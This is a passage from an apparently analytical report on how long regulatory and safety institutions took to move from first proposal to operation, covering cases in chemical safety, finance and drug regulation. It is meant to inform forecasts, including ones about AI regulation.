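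Crow blames the delay largely on the Clinton administration, which said the Board would duplicate the work of the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety. The objection was reasonable, since both agencies already had inspectors and the administration set up a joint programme for them to investigate accidents together.

On 21 April 1995, an explosion at the Napp Technologies plant in Lodi, New Jersey, killed five workers. The EPA and OSHA took two and a half years to publish their report. The report came out a week before Clinton had to decide whether to approve the Board's funding, according to an October 1997 *Washington Post* article quoted by CtW (2016), a coalition of unions. The Environmental Defense Fund, which was lobbying for the Board, gave other examples of the agencies' difficulties. A refinery in Martinez, California,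 had kept EPA officials out after a fatal explosion in January 1997, and OSHA had said it lacked the authority to investigate an explosion at the Hanford nuclear weapons site that May.

In May 1991, six months after Congress created the Board, an explosion at a chemical plant in Sterlington, Louisiana, killed eight people. It was a worse accident than Lodi, but the Board remained without a budget. Lodi, however, was near where Lautenberg had grown up and still lived, and he had written the Board into the 1990 law. He could also point to a Lodi investigation that was going badly. The American Chemical Society's *Chemical Safety Board faces uncertain future* (2017) attributes the pressure for funding to both the Lodi explosion and the stalled inquiries. If the agencies had reported within a year, the case for a separate board would have been much weaker.

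In the autumn of 1997, 79 environmental, labour and health groups campaigned for the Board to be funded. The Chemical Manufacturers Association also called the Board a better option for investigating accidents. Nobody could use the Board's conclusions in a lawsuit against companies, so the companies had little to fear from it. Lautenberg secured $4 million for fiscal year 1998. Clinton could have cancelled the funding with the line-item veto, which briefly allowed presidents to cancel single items of spending, but he let it stand.

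The Board's funding had become law by 3 November 1997. Nine weeks later, on 5 January 1998, the Board opened in four small offices with a staff of four. Explosions killed four workers at an explosives plant in Nevada on 7 January, and the Board began its first investigation the next day. It rented its furniture and borrowed experts from other agencies. The chairman had been waiting since 1994 and had already written a business plan, so some of the preparation came earlier. Still, setting up the Board took perhaps a few months of the 7.1-year wait.

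The Lodi explosion affected the Board's budget the way a trigger affects a bill, but it was not a trigger as defined here because the Board already existed in law. A coder who looks only for events before the statute will miss it. The Board opened 2.7 years after the explosion and at least 9.9 years after the first proposal.

The Board could use its strongest powers, demanding documents and entering plants, as soon as it opened in January 1998. The 1990 law also required it to issue a rule making companies report their accidents. It did so in February 2020, after a court ordered it to.

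### Attempts to close the Board

The Board nearly stopped working soon after it opened. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical Safety Board* (2000) that the Board had begun no new investigations since March 1999. The Board's members were quarrelling with their former chairman over how to run it. The Board recovered, and by 2017 it had investigated about 130 accidents on a budget that never exceeded $12 million a year.

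President Trump's first budget plan, of 16 March 2017, proposed ending the US Chemical Safety Board's funding, according to Boer (2017), in *US Chemical Safety Board Faces the Chopping Block*. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reports that by January 2026 the White House had made five such requests and Congress had refused them all. That month Congress approved $14 million for the Board for fiscal year 2026. The Board then had to request $0 in its *Budget Request FY 2027*, the sixth attempt to end its funding.

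The White House says it wants to close the Board because it duplicates the EPA and OSHA, as the Clinton administration also said. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, told Maui News (*Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*) that the Board can examine causes that no regulation covers, such as tired workers or postponed maintenance. The Senate committee gave much the same answer in 1989. The Lodi investigation supports Barab, but it is a single case from the 1990s, and the agencies might do better now.

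The Board was still working in late 2026. In August it published an update on a deadly tank failure at Longview, Washington, according to PBS News' *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). In October it complained that an Ohio company had ignored its letters about a fatal 2021 explosion, as Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026) reports. The company had pleaded guilty to a federal crime over the explosion, but the Board could not make it reply.

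At the start of December 2026 the Board, like the rest of the government, was running on temporary funding that would expire on 11 December unless Congress extended it (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). An extension looked likely. If funding lapsed, the Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Lapse Plan Summary* (2025) suggests that about 40 of its 44 staff would have to stop work. The longer-term danger was the House bill, which would cut the Board's budget by more than 40%, to $8 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

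The Board was also short of members. A single person ran it from May 2020 to February 2022, according to AIHA's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Gains Two New Members* (2022). Only two of its five seats had been filled since July 2025, which the EPA's inspector general listed among the Board's main challenges (AIHA, 2026). Both members' terms were due to end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board again without a quorum but pledges more ‘terrific work’*. A president could therefore try to stop the Board without repealing its law, by nominating no successors. The Board had already existed in law without confirmed members between 1990 and 1994.

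### Testing powers for an existing agency

The Toxic Substances Control Act gave powers to an existing agency, the EPA, which had opened in December 1970. President Nixon proposed the law in February 1971 to let the EPA demand tests of industrial chemicals and restrict dangerous ones. Both houses of Congress passed versions in 1972 and again in 1973, but they could not agree on how much control the EPA should have over new chemicals before companies sold them.

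Several discoveries then made the dangers of chemicals harder to ignore. In 1974 doctors linked vinyl chloride, an ingredient of plastics, to a rare liver cancer in factory workers. In 1975 the pesticide Kepone poisoned workers in Hopewell, Virginia. President Ford signed the Toxic Substances Control Act on 11 October 1976, 5.7 years after Nixon's proposal.

The EPA already had offices and lawyers, but it did not begin reviewing new chemicals until July 1979, because it first had to list the tens of thousands already on sale to tell which ones were new. That makes the lag 8.4 years. Whether the case belongs in the data is debatable, because the EPA received a separate mandate but ran the programme as one of its own offices. Marking it as a grant of powers is safer, because a forecaster who wants only new bodies can then leave it out.

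The EPA has had the legal power to ban chemicals since January 1977, but that power was much weaker before 2016. The agency banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, and a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome remedy. Congress removed that requirement in June 2016 through the Lautenberg Act.

### A European agency without a disaster

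In 2001 some 100,000 chemicals were on sale in the European Union under rules that required much less testing than for chemicals introduced after 1981. Public authorities were responsible for finding out which of the older chemicals were dangerous, and were assessing them very slowly. Several national governments had been complaining about this since the late 1990s. In February 2001 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published a White Paper proposing to make companies supply the safety data themselves.

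The White Paper proposed giving the central work to an enlarged version of an office that the Commission already ran in Italy. The Commission's draft regulation of October 2003 proposed a separate European Chemicals Agency. Dating the proposal to the White Paper is fair if bodies are matched by function, but a stricter coder could date it to the draft regulation, which would shorten the delay by more than two and a half years.

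Chemical companies fought the plan because of its cost, and the EU adopted a softened regulation on 18 December 2006. The Agency opened in Helsinki on 1 June 2007, 6.3 years after it was first proposed. Its main duties started a year later, 7.3 years after the proposal, when it began taking companies' submissions. EU-wide restrictions on dangerous chemicals under the new system followed in June 2009, though the Commission decides on these and the Agency only advises it.

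No single accident prompted any of this. The harm came from long exposure to many substances, so it was hard to see and even harder to trace to one company. Near misses in aviation were also hard to see, and the reporting system for them took about ten years to arrive. The European case shows that a government can act on this kind of harm somewhat faster, provided the body that drafts its laws wants to.

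### Inspectors for chemical weapons

Diplomats in Geneva began discussing a ban on chemical weapons in the late 1960s. They dealt with biological weapons first, in a 1972 treaty that had no inspectors. Japan proposed a draft chemical ban in 1974 and Britain proposed another in 1976, both with some international verification, but the talks made little progress while the Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory. In April 1984 the United States presented a full draft treaty with very intrusive inspections. Counting from that draft gives a cautious estimate of how long the inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), took to arrive. Counting from the Japanese draft would add ten years.

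Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran throughout the mid-1980s and killed thousands of Kurds with them at Halabja in March 1988. Despite the outcry, governments did not sign the convention until January 1993, after the Soviet Union had accepted compulsory inspections in 1987 and the end of the Cold War had removed most of the remaining obstacles. The convention needed 65 ratifications and entered into force on 29 April 1997.

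The first inspections began weeks later, in June 1997. The International Atomic Energy Agency had taken about five years from its treaty to its first inspection. The OPCW was faster because the governments that signed the convention had set up a preparatory commission in 1993, which hired and trained inspectors while governments waited for ratifications. The convention also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of almost any site in another member's territory. No government used this power in the convention's first 25 years, so the OPCW's full powers date from April 1997 only in a legal sense.

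### What separates the fast cases from the slow

| Institution | First serious proposal | Legal creation | First operation | Years from proposal to creation | Years from creation to operation | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Safety Board | By February 1988 | November 1990 | January 1998 | At least 2.7 | 7.1 | At least 9.9 |
| Toxic Substances Control Act (powers for the EPA) | February 1971 | October 1976 | July 1979 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
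| European Chemicals Agency | February 2001 | December 2006 | June 2008 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 7.3 |
| OPCW | April 1984 (1974 if an earlier draft counts) | April 1997 | June 1997 | 13.0 | 0.1 | 13.1 |

The total lags are all long, but the delays came at different stages. The law creating the Chemical Safety Board, which cannot order companies to do anything, passed soonest after being proposed. The two sets of testing powers took almost six years each, and the treaty took 13. This order is consistent with stronger powers and more negotiating parties slowing agreement, but the evidence is thin. If someone proposed the Board just after Bhopal, its law took 5.9 years, about as long as the testing laws.

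The time from creation to operation depended mainly on what governments had arranged in advance. The OPCW already had trained inspectors. The EU's regulation set the dates when the Agency's work would begin and let it charge companies fees. The Chemical Safety Board needed a new funding vote every year, and it needed presidents to request the money or at least accept it.

Political sponsorship probably mattered as much. The European Commission had designed the new system, and Nixon's administration had proposed the EPA's new powers. In aviation, Eisenhower's adviser planned the Federal Aviation Agency and President Johnson proposed the NTSB, and each opened within six months of its law. But Congress created the Chemical Safety Board, and the next two administrations did not want to pay for it. We cannot tell from one case whether a guaranteed budget would have overcome their reluctance. When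 a legislature creates an oversight body that the executive did not ask for, a forecaster should estimate the time to its first budget separately, because it may take longer than the law did.

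## Finance: central banking, deposit insurance and consumer protection

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) was protecting bank customers within seven months of the law that created it, even though President Franklin Roosevelt had not wanted federal deposit insurance. The Chemical Safety Board, by contrast, waited seven years for funding because two administrations did not want the board. The FDIC's law set a starting date and provided $150 million from the Treasury and a contribution from the Federal Reserve Banks. A guaranteed budget can therefore overcome a president's reluctance, at least when voters are as angry as they were in 1933.

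The law creating the FDIC passed 47 years after the first proposal. The FDIC is one of five American financial institutions that Congress created after a crash, panic or scandal. In four of the five cases, a similar institution had been proposed beforehand, and Congress passed the law within two years of the crisis. The Federal Reserve, which had no agreed plan when its crisis came, took six years.

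### Deposit insurance

Deposit insurance repays customers whose bank fails, so they have less reason to rush to withdraw their money when they hear a rumour. A congressman from Wisconsin introduced the first federal bill on 11 January 1886. According to Calomiris and White (1994), in *The Origins of Federal Deposit Insurance*, Congress had received 149 more by May 1933, and 147 of the 150 died in committee. That was a very poor record even for a period when about 5% of all bills in Congress became law.

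The bills failed because they would have charged all banks the same rate, although some banks were much riskier than others. Many states limited a bank to a single office, and a small bank in a farming district could fail along with the local harvest. These small banks would have received most of the payouts, while large city banks and states with safer banks would have paid for them. Members of Congress from farm states kept introducing bills anyway. Calomiris and White suspect these members were mostly signalling to voters, since few sat on the committees that would decide.

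In December 1913 the Senate voted 54 to 34 for a version of the bill creating the Federal Reserve that included deposit insurance. The House rejected that version by 295 to 59. Eight states meanwhile set up their own insurance schemes, all of which collapsed in the 1920s, partly because insured banks had taken bigger risks. More than 600 banks a year failed in that decade, but this caused little concern in Washington because most were small and rural.

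The Depression spread the losses to the cities. By the FDIC's count, 1,350 banks suspended business in 1930, 2,293 in 1931 and 4,000 in 1933. Henry Steagall of Alabama, who firmly supported deposit insurance, became chairman of the House banking committee only because the Democrat next in line had died. The House passed his bill in May 1932, but Senator Carter Glass of Virginia stopped it in the Senate. Steagall refused any reform that left out insurance, including Glass's plan to separate ordinary banks from investment banks. Roosevelt and the American Bankers Association sided with Glass.

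By Roosevelt's inauguration on 4 March 1933, states across the country had closed their banks or limited withdrawals, and two days later he shut every bank in the United States. This shutdown is the best date for the trigger for deposit insurance. The emergency had been over for months when coverage began, so insurance did not help end it. But voters who had lost savings were now following an issue that Congress had previously settled among banking interests. Senate hearings into Wall Street, led by the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora, also made the big bankers look culpable, so their objections carried less weight. Glass reportedly told the White House that Congress would add insurance to his bill regardless.

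Senator Carter Glass accepted deposit insurance in return for other reforms. The Banking Act of 16 June 1933 separated ordinary from investment banking, gave the Federal Reserve more authority and stopped banks paying interest on certain deposits. Representative Henry Steagall, who had championed insurance, accepted a limit on cover. The administration had obtained a delay until July 1934, but it lost six months of that when Vice President Garner, who favoured insurance, suspended a judge's impeachment trial in the Senate so that Senator Arthur Vandenberg could propose a temporary scheme starting on 1 January 1934. The scheme covered each depositor up to $2,500, enough to protect 97% of depositors in full. It did not cover people whose banks had already failed.

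The FDIC's directors first met on 11 September 1933, and its examiners then had to inspect almost 8,000 state banks in about three months. The temporary insurance scheme covered 13,201 banks on its opening day. The American Bankers Association, which had urged Roosevelt to veto the law, endorsed the temporary scheme in April 1934. The permanent scheme took effect on 23 August 1935.

The FDIC opened 48 years after the 1886 bill. The law passed 0.3 years after the trigger, and the opening followed 0.5 years later. A sceptical coder could object that a bill introduced for show is not a serious proposal. The lag is 20 years if counted from the Senate's vote in 1913, and 1.6 years if counted from the House's vote in 1932. The early bills may also have left the insurance fund to an existing official instead of naming a new body. But matching by function supports the 1886 date, and the failed bills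 were not all for show, since the idea came to a vote in both houses and lost. Calomiris and White think Congress would probably never have adopted deposit insurance without the Depression. If so, without the Depression the FDIC would now be a censored case with a lag of more than 140 years.

### The Federal Reserve

Between 1836 and 1913 the United States had no central bank. Humpage writes in *On the Origins of the Federal Reserve System and Its Structure* that two earlier central banks had linked the term so closely with monopoly and privilege that people avoided it. Without a central bank, nobody was clearly responsible for lending to sound banks when frightened customers withdrew their money. The Federal Reserve counts as a safety institution because it has this responsibility and examines banks, not because it manages the money supply.

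Reformers had been producing plans for decades. The St. Louis Fed lists a commission of 1876, a convention of 1897 and a series of plans named after their authors or the cities where they were written. Paul Warburg, a German-born New York banker, made the case for a central bank in January 1907 and published a plan for a modified one that November. *The Fed's Paternity* (Morris, 2015) dates Warburg's campaign largely to 1906–1912. A private banker's article does not strictly meet the definition of a first serious proposal, but Warburg later worked with the official commission on reform, so November 1907 is a reasonable starting date.

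A severe panic struck New York in October 1907. Congress responded in May 1908 with a law that provided emergency currency and set up the National Monetary Commission to study the problem. The Boston Fed's *Financial Reform in the 20th Century* calls this response feeble. It was also predictable, since no plan had enough support to pass.

In January 1911 the commission's chairman, Senator Nelson Aldrich of Rhode Island, published his own plan for a National Reserve Association, which bankers would largely have run. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Born of a Panic*, legislators and bankers agreed on what was wrong, but Aldrich's sponsorship was a major reason the plan failed, because the South and West saw him as the embodiment of the eastern establishment. The Democrats had won the House in 1910 and, according to *Aldrich Plan (1910)*, blocked Republican bills even though they too thought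 the system needed changing. In 1912 they campaigned against any central bank.

The Democrats won the presidency and both houses of Congress that year, and then created something very like a central bank. Glass, then a congressman, worked out the bill with President Wilson. Bankers would own and help run up to twelve regional reserve banks, but the president would appoint the board in Washington that supervised them. Bankers lost control at the top, and opponents of a central bank accepted one split into regions and given a different name. Many of the best features of the commission's plan went into the Act, according to *Plan Of National Monetary Commission*. As with the first aviation regulator, the dispute had been mainly over who would be in charge.

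Wilson signed the Federal Reserve Act on 23 December 1913, and the reserve banks opened on 16 November 1914. The lag from first proposal was 7.0 years. Almost all of it came after the trigger, whereas the lag for deposit insurance came mostly before its trigger.

### The Securities and Exchange Commission

During the First World War a federal Capital Issues Committee reviewed new stocks and bonds to keep money from going to projects that did not help the war. It soon noticed swindlers persuading people to exchange their government war bonds for worthless shares. According to Markham (2016), the committee asked Congress before disbanding to have a federal regulator review new securities for fraud, but Congress ignored the request. In 1919 Glass, by then Treasury Secretary, had a bill drafted that would have made sellers disclose the facts about their securities (Financial History, 2019).

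The year 1919 is a safer starting date than 1914. In March 1914 the lawyer Samuel Untermyer defended a Senate bill to regulate stock exchanges, according to the Press Association's *Stock Exchanges*. But the bill relied on the Postmaster-General instead of proposing a new regulator. He could have barred publications from the mail if they printed prices from an improperly organised exchange.

Congress did little with these ideas during the boom of the 1920s. One bill, meant to help states enforce their own securities laws, passed the House but failed in the Senate. Congress did not pass a securities law until more than three years after the stock market crash of October 1929, so early 1933 is a better choice of trigger than the crash. Banks were collapsing then, and bankers were admitting to Pecora that they had sold dubious stocks to unwary customers. *Securities Regulation* credits this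 testimony with turning public opinion towards reform.

Roosevelt's first securities bill was poor, and Congress wanted another. Three lawyers, James Landis, Benjamin Cohen and Thomas Corcoran, drafted a replacement in April 1933, according to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*. Their bill became law in May. It required companies selling new securities to publish detailed information about themselves, and an existing agency, the Federal Trade Commission, enforced the rule.

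Regulating the exchanges themselves was harder. In January 1934 a committee Roosevelt had appointed recommended federal licences for exchanges and an administrator to supervise them, as *License on Exchanges* reported at the time. On 9 February Roosevelt asked Congress for a law, in a message the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce (1934) reprinted. Richard Whitney, president of the New York Stock Exchange, organised a huge letter-writing campaign against the bill. Sam Rayburn, who was steering it through the House, later called Whitney's side "the richest and most ruthless lobby Congress had ever known".

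Whitney didn't stop the bill, but he and his allies got Congress to leave several disputed trading practices for the new regulator to study instead of banning them outright. Glass thought the Federal Trade Commission had been too harsh, so he moved an amendment to put a new agency in charge of both securities laws. Business supported him because it hoped to have more influence there, and Landis resisted for the same reason, according to the SEC Historical Society. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is therefore a separate agency partly because of people who wanted weaker enforcement. A study that codes new agencies as strong outcomes and new powers for existing agencies as weak ones would misclassify this case.

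Roosevelt signed the Act on 6 June 1934, and the SEC's five members organised themselves on 2 July. Most of the rules for exchanges took effect on 1 October. By 9 November the SEC had registered 23 exchanges, according to a report by its chairman, Kennedy (1934). The lag is about 15 years counting from 1919, or about 0.7 years counting from the committee's report of January 1934, which was the first to propose an exchange administrator on this model. The longer figure better fits the checking of new securities, although the Federal Trade Commission was already doing that in 1933.

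### The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

The securities laws relied on accountants to check companies' figures, but for almost seventy years the accountants largely policed themselves. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and disciplines the auditors of publicly traded companies, is usually described as a response to the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on 30 July 2002, and the PCAOB began work in 2003. Counted from the bankruptcy, the board took under two years to arrive.

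But John Moss, a congressman from California, had proposed such a board in June 1978, after a series of corporate failures and bribery scandals. His bill would have created a body, supervised by the SEC, to register, inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies. The accounting profession had already set up its own Public Oversight Board and arranged for firms to review one another's work. The SEC was willing to let the profession try regulating itself, Moss left Congress at the end of the year, and the bill died. The PCAOB's lag is about 25 years, and the proposal was inactive for more than 23 of them.

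The accounting profession's voluntary scheme probably lengthened the wait, since legislators could point to it as a reason not to act. Accounting firms also lobbied effectively. When the SEC tried in 2000 to stop auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audited, members of Congress threatened the agency's budget, and the SEC settled for a weaker rule. That year, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from Enron for other services than for the audit.

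Congress was still divided over how to regulate auditors after Enron collapsed. In April 2002 the House passed a bill that left most of the details of a new auditing regulator to the SEC. Paul Sarbanes, chairman of the Senate banking committee, wanted a stronger board with its duties written into law, but accountants and several Republican senators opposed him. His committee approved the bill on 18 June. A week later the telephone company WorldCom admitted to a $3.8 billion accounting fraud. Senators did not want to defend auditors with elections coming in November, and the Senate passed the bill by 97 to 0 on 15 July.

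The accountants still won some concessions. Congress banned auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients but let them sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approved. It ordered a study of whether companies should have to change auditors regularly, instead of requiring them to. The PCAOB must also keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the faults within a year, and its disciplinary hearings are normally private.

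The PCAOB's first chairman resigned before it had properly opened, after a row over his past work for a company accused of fraud. The SEC declared the PCAOB ready on 25 April 2003, and the board's inspectors carried out limited inspections of the four biggest audit firms that year. The SEC approved the board's disciplinary rules in May 2004, which is the best date for when it gained full powers. Public companies fund the PCAOB through fees, so it didn't have to wait for Congress to approve its budget. In 2025 the House voted to merge it into the SEC, but the provision violated the Senate's budget rules.

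### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

In the summer of 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission in "Unsafe at Any Rate", an article in the journal *Democracy*. She modelled it on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, pointing out that an American could not buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of bursting into flames but could easily take out a mortgage with the same chance of ending in eviction. Seven federal agencies already had some responsibility for consumer lending, but it was not the main job of any of them.

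The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, after millions of Americans had taken mortgages they could not repay. The Obama administration proposed a consumer agency in June 2009. Banks, the US Chamber of Commerce, almost all Republicans in Congress and some existing regulators, which would have lost powers to the agency, opposed it. Opponents argued that it would make credit scarcer, and that a regulator concerned only with consumers might weaken banks that other regulators were trying to keep sound.

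This opposition continued, but the Democrats had large majorities and outvoted it with the help of three Republican senators. To keep their votes, the Democrats dropped a requirement that lenders offer simple standard products, exempted most car dealers, and left the routine examination of banks with assets of $10 billion or less to their existing regulators. They put the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) inside the Federal Reserve and let a council of regulators veto its rules by a two-thirds vote. In return, the CFPB got a single director and funding from the Federal Reserve that did not need an annual vote in Congress.

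President Obama signed the Dodd–Frank Act on 21 July 2010, and the CFPB opened exactly a year later, about four years after Warren's article. It could examine big banks at once, but it needed a director before it could use its new powers over payday lenders and other nonbank firms. Forty-four Republican senators had said they would confirm nobody unless Congress changed the bureau's structure. Obama appointed Richard Cordray in January 2012 while the Senate was away. By then, a minority that had failed to stop the law had kept part of it out of use for at least five months. The Supreme Court later ruled this method of appointment unlawful in a similar case. The Senate confirmed Cordray in July 2013.

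Attempts to wind down the CFPB began in February 2025, when President Trump dismissed its director and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, took over as acting head. Vought ordered the staff to stop nearly all work and told the Federal Reserve that he needed no more money for the time being. In April he tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the roughly 1,700 employees, but a judge blocked him. In July Congress cut the limit on the CFPB's funding by almost half. An appeals court panel sided with Vought in August, but in December the full court set that decision aside and agreed to rehear the case.

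The administration also argued that the Federal Reserve could not lawfully fund the CFPB because the Fed was making losses. A judge rejected this argument at the end of December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million. The CFPB still existed in law and had money and staff, but it was doing much less examination and enforcement than in 2024. A hostile Congress could not end its funding simply by failing to vote, as it could with the Chemical Safety Board, but this arrangement gave the CFPB much less protection against a director who did not want to spend the money. A forecaster has to decide whether a regulator in this condition still counts as operating.

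The FDIC had opponents too, but bankers found within months that insurance brought deposits back. Opposition to the CFPB may have lasted because lenders know what it costs them, while most of the borrowers it helps don't know that it helped them. The close party-line vote probably mattered as well.

### Why proposals that were ready moved quickly

A policy window is political scientists' term for a short period in which a stalled idea can pass. In finance, having a plan before the window opened saved time because a law that creates a regulator has to settle whom it covers, who pays and who appoints its head. In 1907 these questions were open, and settling them took six years. By 1933 Congress had been arguing about deposit insurance for decades. Steagall knew that critics would cite the failed state schemes, so he could answer them with a limit on coverage and a fund that spread the risk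 over the whole country.

A complete draft was not always necessary. Landis and his colleagues wrote the Securities Act in a few weeks, but they drew on earlier work. In *Should the Federal Securities Act of 1933 be Modified*, Landis said that the Act contained little that was new, and that a bill that came out of the wartime committee's work had been essentially similar. He also cited British company law and the experience of the states. He was defending the Act against the charge of haste, so he had a reason to stress these precedents, but the Act does resemble them.

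Having a bill ready also helped because a sponsor could force a vote while opponents were still in disgrace, as bankers were in 1933 and accountants were in July 2002. Whitney had longer to organise against the exchange bill of 1934, which took four months of what Time (1934) called "bitter legislative wrangling", and he won more concessions.

Having a plan ready was not enough to get it passed. After the panic of 1907, members of Congress introduced 33 deposit insurance bills between December and the following March, and none became law. The Democrats put the idea in their 1908 platform but lost the election, and the Republicans set up savings accounts at post offices instead. Readiness did not decide which plan won in 1933 either. Allowing banks to open branches across the country would also have made them safer, and support for that idea had grown throughout the 1920s, but Congress made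 only small concessions to it, largely because the public had turned against big banks.

How far a plan had advanced when a crisis struck is better evidence than whether a plan existed, because almost every successful institution turns out to have had a forerunner. Steagall's bill had passed the House nine months before the banks closed, and Sarbanes's had left its committee a week before WorldCom admitted misstating its earnings. In both cases the law passed less than four months after the crisis. Warren's proposal was only an article when the financial crisis began, and the law creating her agency took almost two years.

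| Institution | First serious proposal | Trigger | Legal creation | First operation | Full powers | Years from trigger to creation | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC | January 1886 | March 1933 | June 1933 | January 1934 | August 1935 | 0.3 | 48.0 |
| Federal Reserve | November 1907 | October 1907 | December 1913 | November 1914 | November 1914 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| SEC | 1919 | Early 1933 | June 1934 | October 1934 | October 1934 | About 1.3 | About 15 |
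| PCAOB | June 1978 | December 2001 | July 2002 | 2003 | May 2004 | 0.7 | About 25 |
| CFPB | Summer 2007 | September 2008 | July 2010 | July 2011 | January 2012 (disputed until July 2013) | 1.8 | About 4 |

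## Medicine: drug approval, fertility regulation and patient-safety investigation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. As in the finance cases, Congress moved fastest when a crisis struck while a bill was already well advanced. In 1906, 1938 and 1962, it passed a pending drug bill within nine months of a scandal. The three laws granted very different powers, so they are best timed separately, and anyone who predicts an "FDA for AI" should say which of the three regulators they mean. Britain created a fertility regulator without a disaster to prompt it, and also created an investigator of medical accidents, which the United States still lacks.

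### The Food and Drugs Act of 1906

Congress received its first broad bill to control food and drugs in 1879, but the FDA reports that a decade passed before Congress showed serious interest. By 1906 members had introduced nearly 100 such bills, according to the FDA's *Part I*, a history of the law that passed. Part of the problem was that businesses objected to bills that favored their rivals. Dairy farmers wanted a law against margarine, for example, and distillers of straight whiskey wanted one against blends. Makers of patent medicines, many of which contained alcohol or opium, did not want to reveal their ingredients. Some members of Congress thought the whole matter belonged to the states.

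Harvey Wiley, who became chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture in 1883, campaigned for a law for more than twenty years. From 1902 he fed borax and other preservatives to young volunteers, whom newspapers called the Poison Squad, to see whether they fell ill. Wiley had a government salary and a laboratory to support his work between crises, which few people who propose an institution have. This may be why the idea survived so many failed bills.

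The Senate passed the bill on 21 February 1906, a few days before Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle* came out as a book, though a socialist newspaper had already serialised it. The novel, about Chicago's filthy meat-packing plants, usually gets the credit for the law, and the FDA calls the conditions it described the final force behind the Act. The book's publication is a better explanation for the House vote in June, after the bill had stalled there, than for the Senate vote. The journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams had also been exposing patent medicines in a popular magazine since October 1905, and President Theodore Roosevelt had asked for a law that December. The historian James Harvey Young (1981) describes Roosevelt as a latecomer to the cause who used his influence decisively.

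Roosevelt signed the Food and Drugs Act on 30 June 1906, and it took effect on 1 January 1907, about 28 years after the first bill. Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry enforced it, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Pure Food and Drug Act*. In 1927 the Bureau's regulatory staff became a separate agency, which took the name FDA three years later.

The Act banned adulterated and mislabelled products, but the Bureau could act only once they were on sale, usually by going to court. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that a false claim to cure cancer did not count as mislabelling. Congress then banned false claims of a cure, but only where the government could prove that the seller meant to deceive.

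### Safety review before sale

In June 1933 Royal Copeland, a doctor and senator from New York, introduced a bill to replace the 1906 law. The FDA describes the opposition from industry and advertisers as "total and overwhelming". The agency's staff put together an exhibition of harmful but legal products, and a reporter named it the American Chamber of Horrors. Copeland spent five years rewriting the bill to make it passable. One long dispute, over whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission would police drug advertising, killed a version in 1936 that both houses had already passed in some form.

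In the autumn of 1937 the Massengill company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against bacterial infections. The company had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison similar to antifreeze, without testing the mixture. It killed 107 people, many of them children, according to USP, which sets quality standards for medicines. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which implied that the product contained alcohol; it would have been legal to sell it as a "solution".

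The deaths changed the bill's content as well as speeding its passage. Copeland's original version did not require companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The Secretary of Agriculture proposed licensing new drugs in his November 1937 report on the elixir. On 25 June 1938, President Franklin Roosevelt signed a law that included a safety review, which took effect immediately.

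The lag is therefore 5.0 years for the bill but 0.6 years for the power that made it famous. The shorter figure is misleading on its own, because Congress added the power to a bill that Copeland and his opponents had already spent years negotiating. Without such a bill, a similar proposal would have needed a new one, negotiated from the beginning.

The FDA's *Part II*, its account of the 1938 Act, credits the public outcry over the elixir with propelling the bill through Congress. That is probably right, but other factors helped. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* stresses the women's groups that had defended the bill for years, and doubts whether it would have passed without public support. Congress had also settled the quarrel over advertising in March 1938 by giving the Federal Trade Commission most of the responsibility for regulating it.

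### Proof that a drug works

Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not block it within 60 days. The company had to show that the drug was safe, but not that it worked.

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on the drug industry in December 1959 because he thought medicines cost too much. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) notes that the Federal Trade Commission had examined similar issues in a 1958 report on antibiotics. In April 1961 Kefauver introduced a bill that would have limited drug patents and required proof of effectiveness. Drug companies fought it, and by early summer 1962 other senators had removed much of it.

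Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in many countries also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. An American company applied in 1960 to sell it under the name Kevadon. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence. Each request restarted the 60-day review period, and the company never got permission to sell the drug. About 20,000 Americans still took it, because the company had given it to doctors as part of a trial.

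The German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide in November 1961, but this did little for Kefauver's bill. The trigger is better dated to 15 July 1962, when the *Washington Post* put Kelsey's story on its front page. Congress then passed the bill unanimously, according to the FDA, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, twelve weeks after the article.

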